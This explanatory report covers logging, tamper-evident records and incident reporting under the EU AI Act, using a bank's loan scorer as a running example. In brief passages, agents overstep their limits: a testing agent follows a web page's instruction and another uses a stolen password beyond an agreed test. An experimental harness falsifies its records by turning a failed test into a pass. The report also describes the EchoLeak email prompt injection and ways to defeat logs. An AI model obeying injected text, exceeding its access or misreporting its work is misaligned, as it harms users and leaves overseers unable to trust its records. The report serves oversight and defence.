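Only remote biometric identification systems, such as one that compares faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist, have a list of minimum log contents. The log must record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the results. Because a minimal log includes input data only for matches, it could help someone the police wrongly stopped, but it wouldn't show how often the system missed a person on the watchlist.

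*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that the Act prescribes no minimum log content for credit scoring. Article 12 also does not mention tampering, signatures or integrity, so an ordinary file that an administrator can edit unnoticed seems to satisfy its wording.

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026). Both articles apply only to logs under the provider's or deployer's control.

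Six months is a short time to keep logs of mortgage decisions. Suppose a bank refuses a family's application in January 2028, and a newspaper reports in September that the scorer has been marking down applicants from one district. If the bank kept its logs only for the minimum period, it deleted the family's entry in July. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could still read how the scorer was supposed to work, but not what it did in this case. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably requires a longer period for mortgages, but the Act doesn't specify how much longer. Financial record-keeping rules may fill the gap for banks, although Mahale notes that those rules weren't designed to show which part of an AI system caused a decision.

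Article 86 of the Act lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. On Mahale's reading, this right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support an explanation. But the European Union's exemption for older systems seems to cover this right too, so a bank could argue that it owes no explanation for a scorer it already uses, which would leave many applicants with neither a log nor an explanation.

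### What the technical standards add

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Mahale found the Commission's request for a logging standard circular, because the request is for specifications covering "all elements referred to in Article 12", and Article 12 contains very little detail.

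The European Committee for Standardization's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* goes further than the Act on retention. Where a possible harm is irreversible, operators would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a medical system, that could mean many years. A bank might argue that the longer period does not apply to a wrongly refused loan, because money can repair the harm.

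Under the draft, logs would have to explain less. The draft defines traceability as the ability to check from the logs that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing why the scorer marked down one family.

ISO/IEC's international draft 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry as a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Events worth logging can come from ordinary operation, such as a software error, from automated monitoring, such as a warning that the model no longer fits current data, or from human oversight, such as an override. Organisations must work out what integrity protection their logs need, but the draft mentions checks for tampering only as something that logging "can include". Under the draft, the technical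 documentation should also explain what happens when the log runs out of space. A system that overwrites its oldest entries could break the six-month rule without anyone noticing.

Neither standard is finished. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. The European standard is projected to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duties apply to the bank. It relies on the international text for some requirements, and the European edition of that text is due two weeks later. The software company will probably have to design its log from the drafts and correct it afterwards.

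### A log entry for one loan decision

Suppose that on 14 March 2028 the scorer recommends refusing a mortgage and a loan officer disagrees. The log entry below would serve all three purposes in Article 12, though no law or finished standard prescribes it.

| Field | Sample entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and event | 004417, human override | Find the entry and count similar events |
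| Time | Scored at 10:31:07, decided at 10:42:50 | Put events in order and see how long the review took |
| Model version | Loan scorer 4.2.1, cut-off table 17 | Rerun the case with the same model and rules |
| Input reference | Application 88213, snapshot 3, with its hash | Find exactly the data that the scorer received |
| Output | Score 561, cut-off 600, refuse; main factor: four months in current job | Compare the result with those of similar applicants |
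| Human reviewer | Loan officer, staff number 2207 | Ask the person who decided |
| Override | Yes, from refuse to approve | Measure how often staff disagree with the scorer |
| Reason | Applicant moved between wards of one hospital; payslips cover nine years | Judge the override and look for a recurring fault |

The input field refers to the family's documents instead of copying them, which keeps payslips out of a file that many people may read. The bank therefore has to keep the referenced snapshot for as long as the log. If the field pointed to the live application and the family later corrected its income, an investigator would rerun the scorer on different data from the original run. The software company likewise has to keep version 4.2.1 in working order, because the version number in the log is of little use if nobody can run that version.

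The log also needs to record when an officer agrees with a recommendation. If the bank logged only overrides, it couldn't distinguish an officer who checked a case and agreed from one who never opened it. Suppose an officer handled 400 recommended refusals in a month, changed none of them and spent an average of nine seconds on each. The short review time would be stronger evidence of carelessness than the lack of overrides, since the scorer might have been right every time.

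*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in companies' compliance, treats a different list of fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, an input reference, the output, the operator's identity and risk flags, although Article 12 doesn't list these for most systems. *Decision Trace Schema* criticizes the practice of having each system's designers work out their own fields from the legal text. Two banks could therefore both claim to comply while keeping logs that a regulator can't compare.

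### What an agent's log needs besides

The scorer makes one calculation per application, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps and choose many of them itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts accident-investigation methods from other safety-critical fields and sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are faults in the agent's training or the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as an unclear request or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's work, such as overlooking a warning, though the label doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

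To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs much more than the bank's eight fields:

- the user's requests and the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt;
- everything the agent read, including web pages, emails and the results of its tools;
- the model's written reasoning, its answers, and every action it took or attempted;
- the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, such as filters that block or alter text;
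- each tool's name, version, permissions and errors, and its state before, during and after use;
- the settings needed to repeat the run, such as the exact model version and the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices.

Kainan and Hershman would also record which session started the current one, which model the user requested, and which model ran. The two models can differ, for instance when Anthropic's classifiers send a flagged request to a weaker model.

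In the earlier example, the testing agent T-07 crashed the hospital's portal with an aggressive scan. If it had followed an instruction on a web page to scan at full speed, the page's text would reveal the attack. If it had misread the scanner's manual, its written reasoning might show the mistake. Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at an action, so investigators should treat it as a lead to check against other evidence.

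EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little anyone can conclude without such records. It let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public reports explained the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults might need different repairs. The example is a good argument for keeping the records, but the paper doesn't test whether they help investigators reach better conclusions.

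Even a complete transcript may not show which step caused the outcome. Mahale demonstrates this with an invented chain of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. The first and third steps have no effect on the outcome. The second is a retrieval, like looking up an applicant's payment history, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of these two steps' results.

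An investigator can test how much a step in a run mattered by drawing it again at random and replaying everything after it. In a run where the retrieval, the tool call and the outcome were all 1, redrawing the irrelevant first step lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0.5 if the later steps also run afresh, because that redraws the retrieval too. Redrawing the retrieval itself has the same effect, so the two steps look equally important. If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, the first step's effect falls to exactly zero and the retrieval's stays at 0.5.

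This is a strong argument for logging the randomness as well as the text, but doing so doesn't solve the whole problem. In about one run in ten, the retrieval also shows an effect of zero, because its direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancel out. On a real service, a saved seed may also fail to reproduce the run, since a model's output can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. Mahale didn't test a working credit system, so the paper doesn't show how often ordinary logs would mislead an investigator.

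### Failures between people and the system

A log can record every technical step without showing who was supposed to be in charge. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI do high-risk work together, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to satisfy Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about roles, delegation and oversight, and proposes a minimum trace with six elements, illustrated here with examples from the bank.

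| Proposed record | What it might capture at the bank |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The scorer passes a borderline case to a loan officer |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The manual calls the score advice, but officers always follow it |
| Oversight checkpoints | An officer opens the file and confirms or changes the result |
| Repair episodes | An officer finds a wrong income figure and has the case scored again |
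| Grounding signals | The officer's screen shows the same payslips that the scorer used |
| Final ownership of the decision | A named officer signs the approval |

The evidence for the proposal is limited to a made-up hiring process and the dispute over Air Canada's chatbot. These examples can illustrate the problem, but they don't show how common it is, or that a more detailed log would have prevented the airline's mistake or changed the ruling. A better test would be to give investigators the records of real failures, with and without the extra fields, and compare their findings.

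The legal argument is also open to doubt, because Article 12 requires the names of the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers chose not to require them elsewhere. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies instead on Article 14, which requires that people can understand, override and stop a high-risk system. The paper accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but argues that such a log can't always prove that effective oversight was possible. Article 14 seems the sounder basis for recording when and how the loan officer reviewed a case. A companion European standard on human oversight might eventually settle the point. Its draft was open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

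Recording who oversaw the system may also take more work than recording what the software did. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging with an open-source tool in about 32 person-hours over two working days. Its engineers could then trace what the AI had done, but the log identified only the customer's organisation, not the person overseeing the system. To add that person, the company would have to change its login and logging software and deal with possible privacy objections. One company's experience can't establish how much work is typical, but it suggests that small firms can manage basic technical logging.

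### How much storage a log takes

Logs of simple decisions are cheap to store. If a very busy lender makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and each entry takes 5 kilobytes, the log grows by 5 gigabytes a day. After 183 days, about six months, it reaches 915 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte drive. After ten years it reaches about 18 terabytes, which is still a modest amount for a bank. Storage costs therefore don't justify deleting loan decisions after six months, though protecting applicants' privacy may.

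Storing full agent transcripts would take about 400 times as much space as a log without them. If each of the million daily tasks leaves 2 megabytes of prompts, web pages, tool results and reasoning, the log grows by 2 terabytes a day and reaches 366 terabytes over 183 days. Screenshots would add more. According to ISO/IEC, logging can also slow a system down and make it more complex.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation requires the logs. They recommend a longer initial period for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using people's accounts. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules.

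A similar scheme would cut the storage needed for transcripts to less than a fifth of the full amount. The operator could keep every transcript for 30 days (60 terabytes). For the remaining 153 days, it could keep only the 1% that its software flags (about 3 terabytes). Keeping a 5-kilobyte entry for every task throughout would add about 1 terabyte, for a total of roughly 64 terabytes.

A thirty-day retention period works only if someone notices the problem before the transcript is deleted. That is long enough for a hospital portal crash, which people notice quickly, but far too short for discrimination in lending, which may become visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions over a year. An operator should therefore set the period according to how long the likely harms take to surface.

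### Who holds the log and who may read it

Suppose the bank replaces its scorer with an agent that runs on another company's model. The bank might have the application, the software company might have a list of the agent's steps, and the AI company might have the full transcript. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that no single log captures the complete decision in such systems.

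The six-month rule applies to the provider and the deployer of the high-risk system. It doesn't seem to cover a company that only supplies the model, and that company may delete its copy of the transcript after 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they normally store no copy. The bank's log entry could then refer to a transcript that nobody has.

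To avoid this, the bank or the software company can save everything it sends to the model and everything it gets back, but it can't save reasoning that the AI company doesn't disclose. From December 2027, Article 25 will require a written agreement between the software company and the AI company that supplies its model. That agreement is the obvious place to set retention periods and commit the AI company to providing records after an incident.

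Once the postponed rules apply, a national authority will be able to demand the provider's logs under Article 21(2) by giving reasons. Mahale observes that the provider will have chosen how detailed those logs are. The EU's AI Office can also order the operators it supervises to retain data and documents that it needs to check compliance, but the order is useful only if it arrives before the deletion date. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can get records through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, which may request them from the provider or the deployer. Under the Act, the refused family can get an explanation through Article 86 but cannot access the log.

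The bank can largely decide which of its staff may read the log. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft international standard leaves permission to read, write or delete entries to each organisation's governance rules. Outsiders need permission and must be able to store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them. A sensible arrangement would let the scorer write entries automatically and let loan officers add their reasons without changing existing entries. Compliance staff and auditors could read the whole log. Deletion should require someone outside the lending department, because the officer who spent nine seconds on each refusal and the manager who set that officer's targets would both have a motive to remove the evidence.

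## How can anyone tell whether a log has been altered?

Rules about who may delete log entries work only if the people who run the database follow them. Suppose a loan officer approved a family's mortgage in March 2028 despite a score of 561, below the cut-off of 600, and the bank's lending manager now wants fewer such overrides on the record. If a friendly administrator changes 561 to 611 and removes the override, an auditor reading an ordinary log has no reason to suspect the change.

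Tamper-evident logging lets the auditor find out, as long as someone outside the bank holds a few bytes that date from before the change.

### Hashes and chains

Hashes can reveal changes to a log. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Someone who keeps the hash of a log entry can therefore check later whether the entry has changed, without keeping a copy of it. This method relies on nobody being able to find two different inputs with the same hash.

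A hash chain links the entries of a log. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses one in a system that approves or refuses AI agents' actions. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on every entry before it. If the administrator edits the third entry, h₃ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. The software must write each entry in one standard format, because listing the same fields in a different order would also change the hash and raise a false alarm.

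An auditor cannot detect every alteration from the chain alone. H is public, so the administrator can edit an entry and recompute every later hash, which leaves no broken links. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, since the shorter chain is still valid. The auditor can detect either change only by comparing the chain with a hash that someone saved earlier. This comparison is slow for a long log, because the auditor may have to recompute every link after the entry being checked.

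### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree makes the check much faster by hashing entries in pairs, then pairs of the resulting hashes, until only one hash, the root, remains. If we label the eight log entries 004415 to 004422 as e₁ to e₈, the loan officer's override, entry 004417, is e₃.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | L₁ to L₈, where Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ eᵢ) |
| Pairs | A = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂), B = H(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄), C = H(1 ‖ L₅ ‖ L₆), D = H(1 ‖ L₇ ‖ L₈) |
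| Fours | E = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B), F = H(1 ‖ C ‖ D) |
| Root | R = H(1 ‖ E ‖ F) |

The 0 and 1 at the start distinguish the two kinds of hash, so nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as a log entry.

Suppose the auditor has entry e₃ and a copy of R from a trusted source. To prove that e₃ is in the log, the bank sends the three hashes L₄, A and F. The auditor computes L₃ from the entry, combines it with L₄ to get B, combines A with B to get E, and combines E with F to get a root. If this root equals the saved R, the entry was in the log in exactly this form when the bank computed R. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven applicants' entries.

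If the administrator changes 561 to 611, only the hashes L₃, B, E and R change, and the new root won't match the saved one. The bank can't fix the mismatch by sending different values for L₄, A or F, because getting back to the old root would mean finding two inputs with the same hash.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A lender that makes a million decisions a day would take almost three years to fill such a log. With a plain chain, proving that the first entry is still there could take up to 34 gigabytes of hashes for the same log. Proofs in working systems can be larger than the minimum, but they are still small. *Right to History* (2026) cites 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

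### Signed roots and outside witnesses

The bank should sign each root together with the time and the number of entries. The signature stops the bank from later denying that it issued the root and anyone else from forging one. The number of entries matters because some designs fill up an uneven tree by repeating the last entry. A log of seven entries would then have the same root as a log of eight in which the seventh entry appears twice.

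The auditor also has to get the bank's public key from somewhere other than the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) rules out trusting a key just because it is stored beside the signature, since a forger could replace both.

Even with signatures, the bank could rewrite the log and sign a new root. Detecting this requires witnesses, outside parties such as the bank's external auditor and its regulator, that keep copies of the signed roots. If the bank sent them a root every hour, each would receive 768 bytes of hashes a day plus the signatures, and none of the applicants' data. The administrator could still alter entries made since the last root, so sending roots more often would leave new entries exposed for less time.

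The witnesses also need to know that each new root extends the old log instead of replacing it. A consistency proof shows this. Suppose a witness saved the root when the log had six entries and receives another when it has eight. In terms of the hashes above, the two roots are

R₆ = H(1 ‖ E ‖ C) and R₈ = H(1 ‖ E ‖ H(1 ‖ C ‖ D)).

The bank sends E, C and D, and the witness computes both roots. If both match, the first six entries are the same in the two logs. If the administrator changed e₃ in between, E would have changed too, and no single value of E would give both roots. A consistency proof for a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes. If the proof fails, the witness knows that someone rewrote the log, but not who did it or why.

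### Keys that expire after each entry

Witnesses guard against a dishonest bank, while forward security guards against an outsider who breaks into the machine that writes the log and steals its secret key. The machine uses key Kᵢ to compute a tag for entry i, then computes the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), and erases Kᵢ. The auditor keeps the first key somewhere else and can recompute all the others. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds K₅₀₁ and can forge everything from then on, but can't run the hash function backwards to get K₅₀₀.

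Attackers have found ways around this. Many logging systems queue events before protecting them, so an attacker who gains control quickly enough can edit the queue. Some systems also store their tags in readable form, which lets an attacker delete the newest entries and restore an older tag. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that closes both gaps by tagging each event immediately and encrypting the stored tags. But no scheme of this kind can guarantee that entries written after the break-in are genuine. The bank itself could also secretly keep its old keys and use them to alter earlier entries undetected.

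### Where the method comes from

These ideas are much older than today's AI systems. Haber and Stornetta worked out how to time-stamp digital documents in 1991, and *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the use of Merkle trees for time-stamping to the early 1990s. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey studied how to protect the existing log on a machine that an attacker later takes over. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* assumed that the party keeping the log might be dishonest, so auditors had to keep challenging it to prove that events were still there. Their tree handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second.

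Certificate Transparency applied the method across the web. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and a certificate issued to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as another site. The standard, first published in 2013, puts certificates in public logs, where anyone can look for suspicious ones. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that browsers should eventually refuse certificates that are not in a log, which would force issuers to take part. Website owners have a strong reason to search these logs for their own names. Nobody outside a bank has a similar reason to watch its loan log, which is private anyway, so the law or a contract would have to appoint witnesses.

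### What recent AI systems do, and what it costs

Few AI products use any of these methods. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found only two approaches in its survey that protected their records with any tamper-evident or cryptographic method. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. The measurements below come from research software and early versions of products.

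*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents the most complete design. The system records each action an agent proposes, the rules and human approvals that applied, and what the action changed. It chains these events, groups every 100 of them into a Merkle tree, and chains the trees' roots as well. It publishes the roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep, instead of relying on a chosen witness.

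Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because no later entry depended on that event. Adding the trees raised detection to ten out of ten. These results follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the software works. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, but $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

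Beshane's system gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision about whether a request complies with policy. The receipt shows whether the record of the decision has reached permanent storage or is still in memory, where a crash could destroy it. Someone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record and a proof that it is in the log. Shaw's system returns no answer until the database has saved the decision.

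*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) splits the work between a planner that drafts an action, a gate that approves it, an executor that carries it out and an auditor that reviews the records. The system's log lost records even without an attacker. When two programs wrote to it at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs the loss was 31.32%. A lock that let only one program write at a time stopped the losses. The software also skipped damaged lines without warning when it read the log, so nobody would learn that the log was incomplete without a separate check.

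| System | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Recording one event with the full design | About 48 microseconds (median) and 512 bytes |
| Beshane | Signed receipt while the record is still in memory | About 142 microseconds (median); 27,200 requests a second |
| Beshane | Signed receipt after the record reaches permanent storage | About 16 milliseconds (median); 240 requests a second |
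| Shaw | Decisions for one customer, each saved before the answer | 58.5 a second (median of five repetitions) |
| Jing | Writing with the lock | About 4.5 times as long as without it |

The rows suggest that hashing takes little time and that the delay comes mainly from waiting for storage. They can't be used to rank the systems, which ran on different machines and did different work. Results for *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library for recording AI workflows, are consistent with this. Its hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding plain entries to a list, but still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core.

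These speeds are enough for most lenders. A million decisions a day is fewer than 12 a second on average, or about 35 a second if they all arrive within eight working hours. Shaw's system handled that higher rate in its median repetition but reached only 19 a second in its slowest. A lender could increase its speed by splitting its log into several chains, since four customers with separate chains together completed about three times as many decisions as one.

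Logs that record everything a computer's programs do are harder to protect, because they grow much faster. Zhao and colleagues found that some tamper-evident systems lost up to 98% of their data under heavy load, while Nitro, another such system, lost almost none. When an agent runs commands directly on a computer, a burst of activity could therefore cause the log to lose important events.

### An unaltered record can still be false

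A hash chain protects a log entry only from changes made after it is written, so it can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a coding agent's harness, the software around the model, which usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to the harness and then made it falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. The faked tool calls that reviewers found after OpenAI's July 2026 incident would also have passed.

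Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, two AI reviewers each flagged about half of them. A third flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered records.

A second record, written where the harness can't reach it, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with every program the agent started and every file it changed. They then compared the two records mechanically. Anything missing from the harness's record was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or a change. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also revealed an accidental fault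 in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. On 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent had rejected a reply from the model and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before reporting the result to the model, so the log of traffic between them also showed a pass. The log of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had recorded that the test program ended with an error. But that log records only whether a program succeeded, so it would miss a false detail in the output of a successful program.

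The operator may also control both records. The AI provider's copy can then serve as a third record, and in this study it matched the outside log on all 708 calls to the model. This check is unavailable if the bank has a zero-retention agreement with the provider. If the family's payslips were forged before they reached the bank, comparing records wouldn't reveal it, because every record would show the same wrong income.

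### Events that never reached the log

If an agent sends four emails but logs only three, the three entries can still carry valid signatures and form an unbroken chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no check of such a log can establish that every email followed the rules. The proof compares a history in which the agent sent three permitted emails with one in which it also sent a forbidden email and didn't log it. If no independent record would differ between the two, an auditor sees the same evidence in both and must reach the same verdict, so a verdict of "all permitted" would be wrong in the second. A mail server's own record would reveal the fourth email.

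A claim of full compliance is therefore easier to disprove than to confirm. One forbidden email can disprove it if the record of approvals is complete, but confirming it requires evidence about every email the agent sent.

Entries can also be lost by accident. Shaw set a database to report entries as saved slightly before they were, then crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, and every chain still passed verification. With the normal setting, Shaw found no missing decisions across 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Some of those runs had no failure, and the rest covered 13 kinds of failure. The log did record some decisions that the client never received and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline, so an auditor can't assume that an agent carried out every action the log lists as approved.

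Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures of AI agents, separate recorders number every model call, tool call, message between agents, change to memory and delegation. If a recorder's log goes from 42 to 44, entry 43 is missing. But an action that bypasses the recorder gets no number, so it leaves no gap. Losing the newest entries leaves no gap either, and the loss can be detected only if someone outside knows how far the count had reached.

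Operators can make the recorder harder to bypass by having tools refuse any request that has not passed through it. The tool's owner can also keep a record. If Dana Ruiz's testing agent used a stolen password to reach a hospital server outside the agreed test, the security firm's log might show nothing, but the hospital's own log could show the login. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request issue a signed receipt. A log that stores these receipts could still leave some out, so the paper suggests sending them to several independent logs. A receipt would then be missing from the record only if every log omitted it. This does not help if the service never issues a receipt.

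Secure hardware can let an outsider check that nobody has replaced the recorder with one that skips entries, by issuing a signed statement of which program it is running. HANSARD already keeps its signing keys in such hardware, in a trusted execution environment that the rest of the computer can't read. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the outside check for future work and warn that an attacker might steal the key that signs the statement or extract secrets indirectly. The hardware also can't verify that what it records is true, or that the agent can't reach the tool without going through the recorder.

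### Different logs for different people

A dishonest operator can keep two logs. The bank could show its regulator a version in which applicants from every district get similar scores, and show a refused family's lawyer the real one. Each version would have valid signatures, correct roots and working proofs. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes the same attack on web certificates, in which the log's operator shows browsers a copy with a malicious certificate and shows the people looking for such certificates a copy without it.

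Only comparing the two roots exposes the fraud. In the tests of Agent Flight Recorder, hash chains and Merkle trees never detected a second version of the log, while published roots exposed it every time. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, likewise found that the certificate system's transparency guarantee fails if the log's operator is dishonest. Even with an honest operator, the guarantee holds only after the delay the rules allow for adding new certificates.

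The simplest remedy is for witnesses to compare the roots they receive. *Fortress* (2026) proposes doing this through people's existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app, instead of a separate public noticeboard. The bank's regulator, its auditor and the maker of its scoring software already deal with one another, so they could compare roots with little extra effort. The family's lawyer could then ask any of them whether the root behind the bank's evidence matches theirs.

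A public blockchain makes more sense when the companies in a dispute have not agreed on a witness they all trust. Everyone can read the same published roots, and the bank can't quietly replace one. It could still delay publishing a root while it edits the newest entries, so someone has to check that roots are published on time. The blockchain stores only the roots, so if the bank loses or destroys the log, they prove that it existed but can't restore its contents.

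Witnesses find a split only after the bank has shown someone the false version, and they may never find it if they don't compare roots or if they help the bank hide it. Choosing witnesses with different interests reduces the risk that they will help the bank. The software company may not want regulators to see that its scorer is biased, so it shouldn't be the only witness.

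## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

A tamper-evident log helps outsiders only if they know that something has gone wrong. Reporting laws therefore specify which failures companies must disclose, to whom and by when. The EU has one reporting duty for AI systems whose use makes them high-risk and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report incidents.

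The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets the reporting rules for high-risk systems. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, covers general-purpose models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the incident definition and reporting deadlines in California's SB 53.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
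|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident: death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some providers | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
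| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Same as for Article 73 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident, of which there are four kinds | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Civil penalties, which the Attorney General can seek |

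The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the EU fines for not reporting a high-risk system's failure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) states that the same fines apply to breaches of Article 55. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models tells signatories how to carry out the Article 55 duty. Companies that don't sign it have only the phrase "without undue delay" as guidance.

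New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and both use California's definition of the term. New York's legislators had first tied reporting to much greater harm, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

### How the EU deadlines work

Suppose the newspaper report about the loan scorer's bias against one district appears on 4 September 2028. The bank must immediately tell the software company that made the scorer. The software company must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the scorer caused the problem, or that this is reasonably likely, and by 19 September at the latest. The 15-day limit may start when the bank finds out, because Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the bank waited ten days before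 telling the software company, the company might have only five left.

The deadline falls to two days for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A company that sells the same scorer to banks in five countries would therefore have to find out quickly whether all five have the problem. Article 73 eases this by allowing an incomplete first report, with a complete one to follow. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority has seven days from the first notification to take appropriate measures.

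Some unfair refusals are too minor to report. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance covers only breaches that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale. One of its examples is credit scoring that excludes people who live in certain places. The bank's case would therefore probably qualify, but one family's wrongly refused mortgage probably would not. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how to count harm from a single model that is spread across many people. A provider that treats each refusal as a separate small event may never report the pattern.

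Article 73 also avoids some double reporting. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, it needs to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. This could apply to a bank that builds its own scorer. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices, so a manufacturer whose device injures a patient would report the injury under medical device law instead.

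### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties probably does not cover Article 73. An online edition of the Act lists it as applying from 2 August 2026, and Schwab and colleagues, who took the Digital Omnibus into account, treat it as binding and in force. It belongs to the part of the Act on monitoring products after sale, while the postponed duties mostly concern how companies design, document and use a system. For example, some deployers' duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights applies only from 2 December 2027 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

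It is less clear whether Article 73 has any practical effect yet. It binds only providers of "high-risk AI systems", and a provider could argue that no system has that status until the postponed rules apply. The software company could also argue that the exemption for older systems covers reporting. Until a court or regulator decides, a provider is safest reporting, because a report costs far less than a fine of 3% of turnover.

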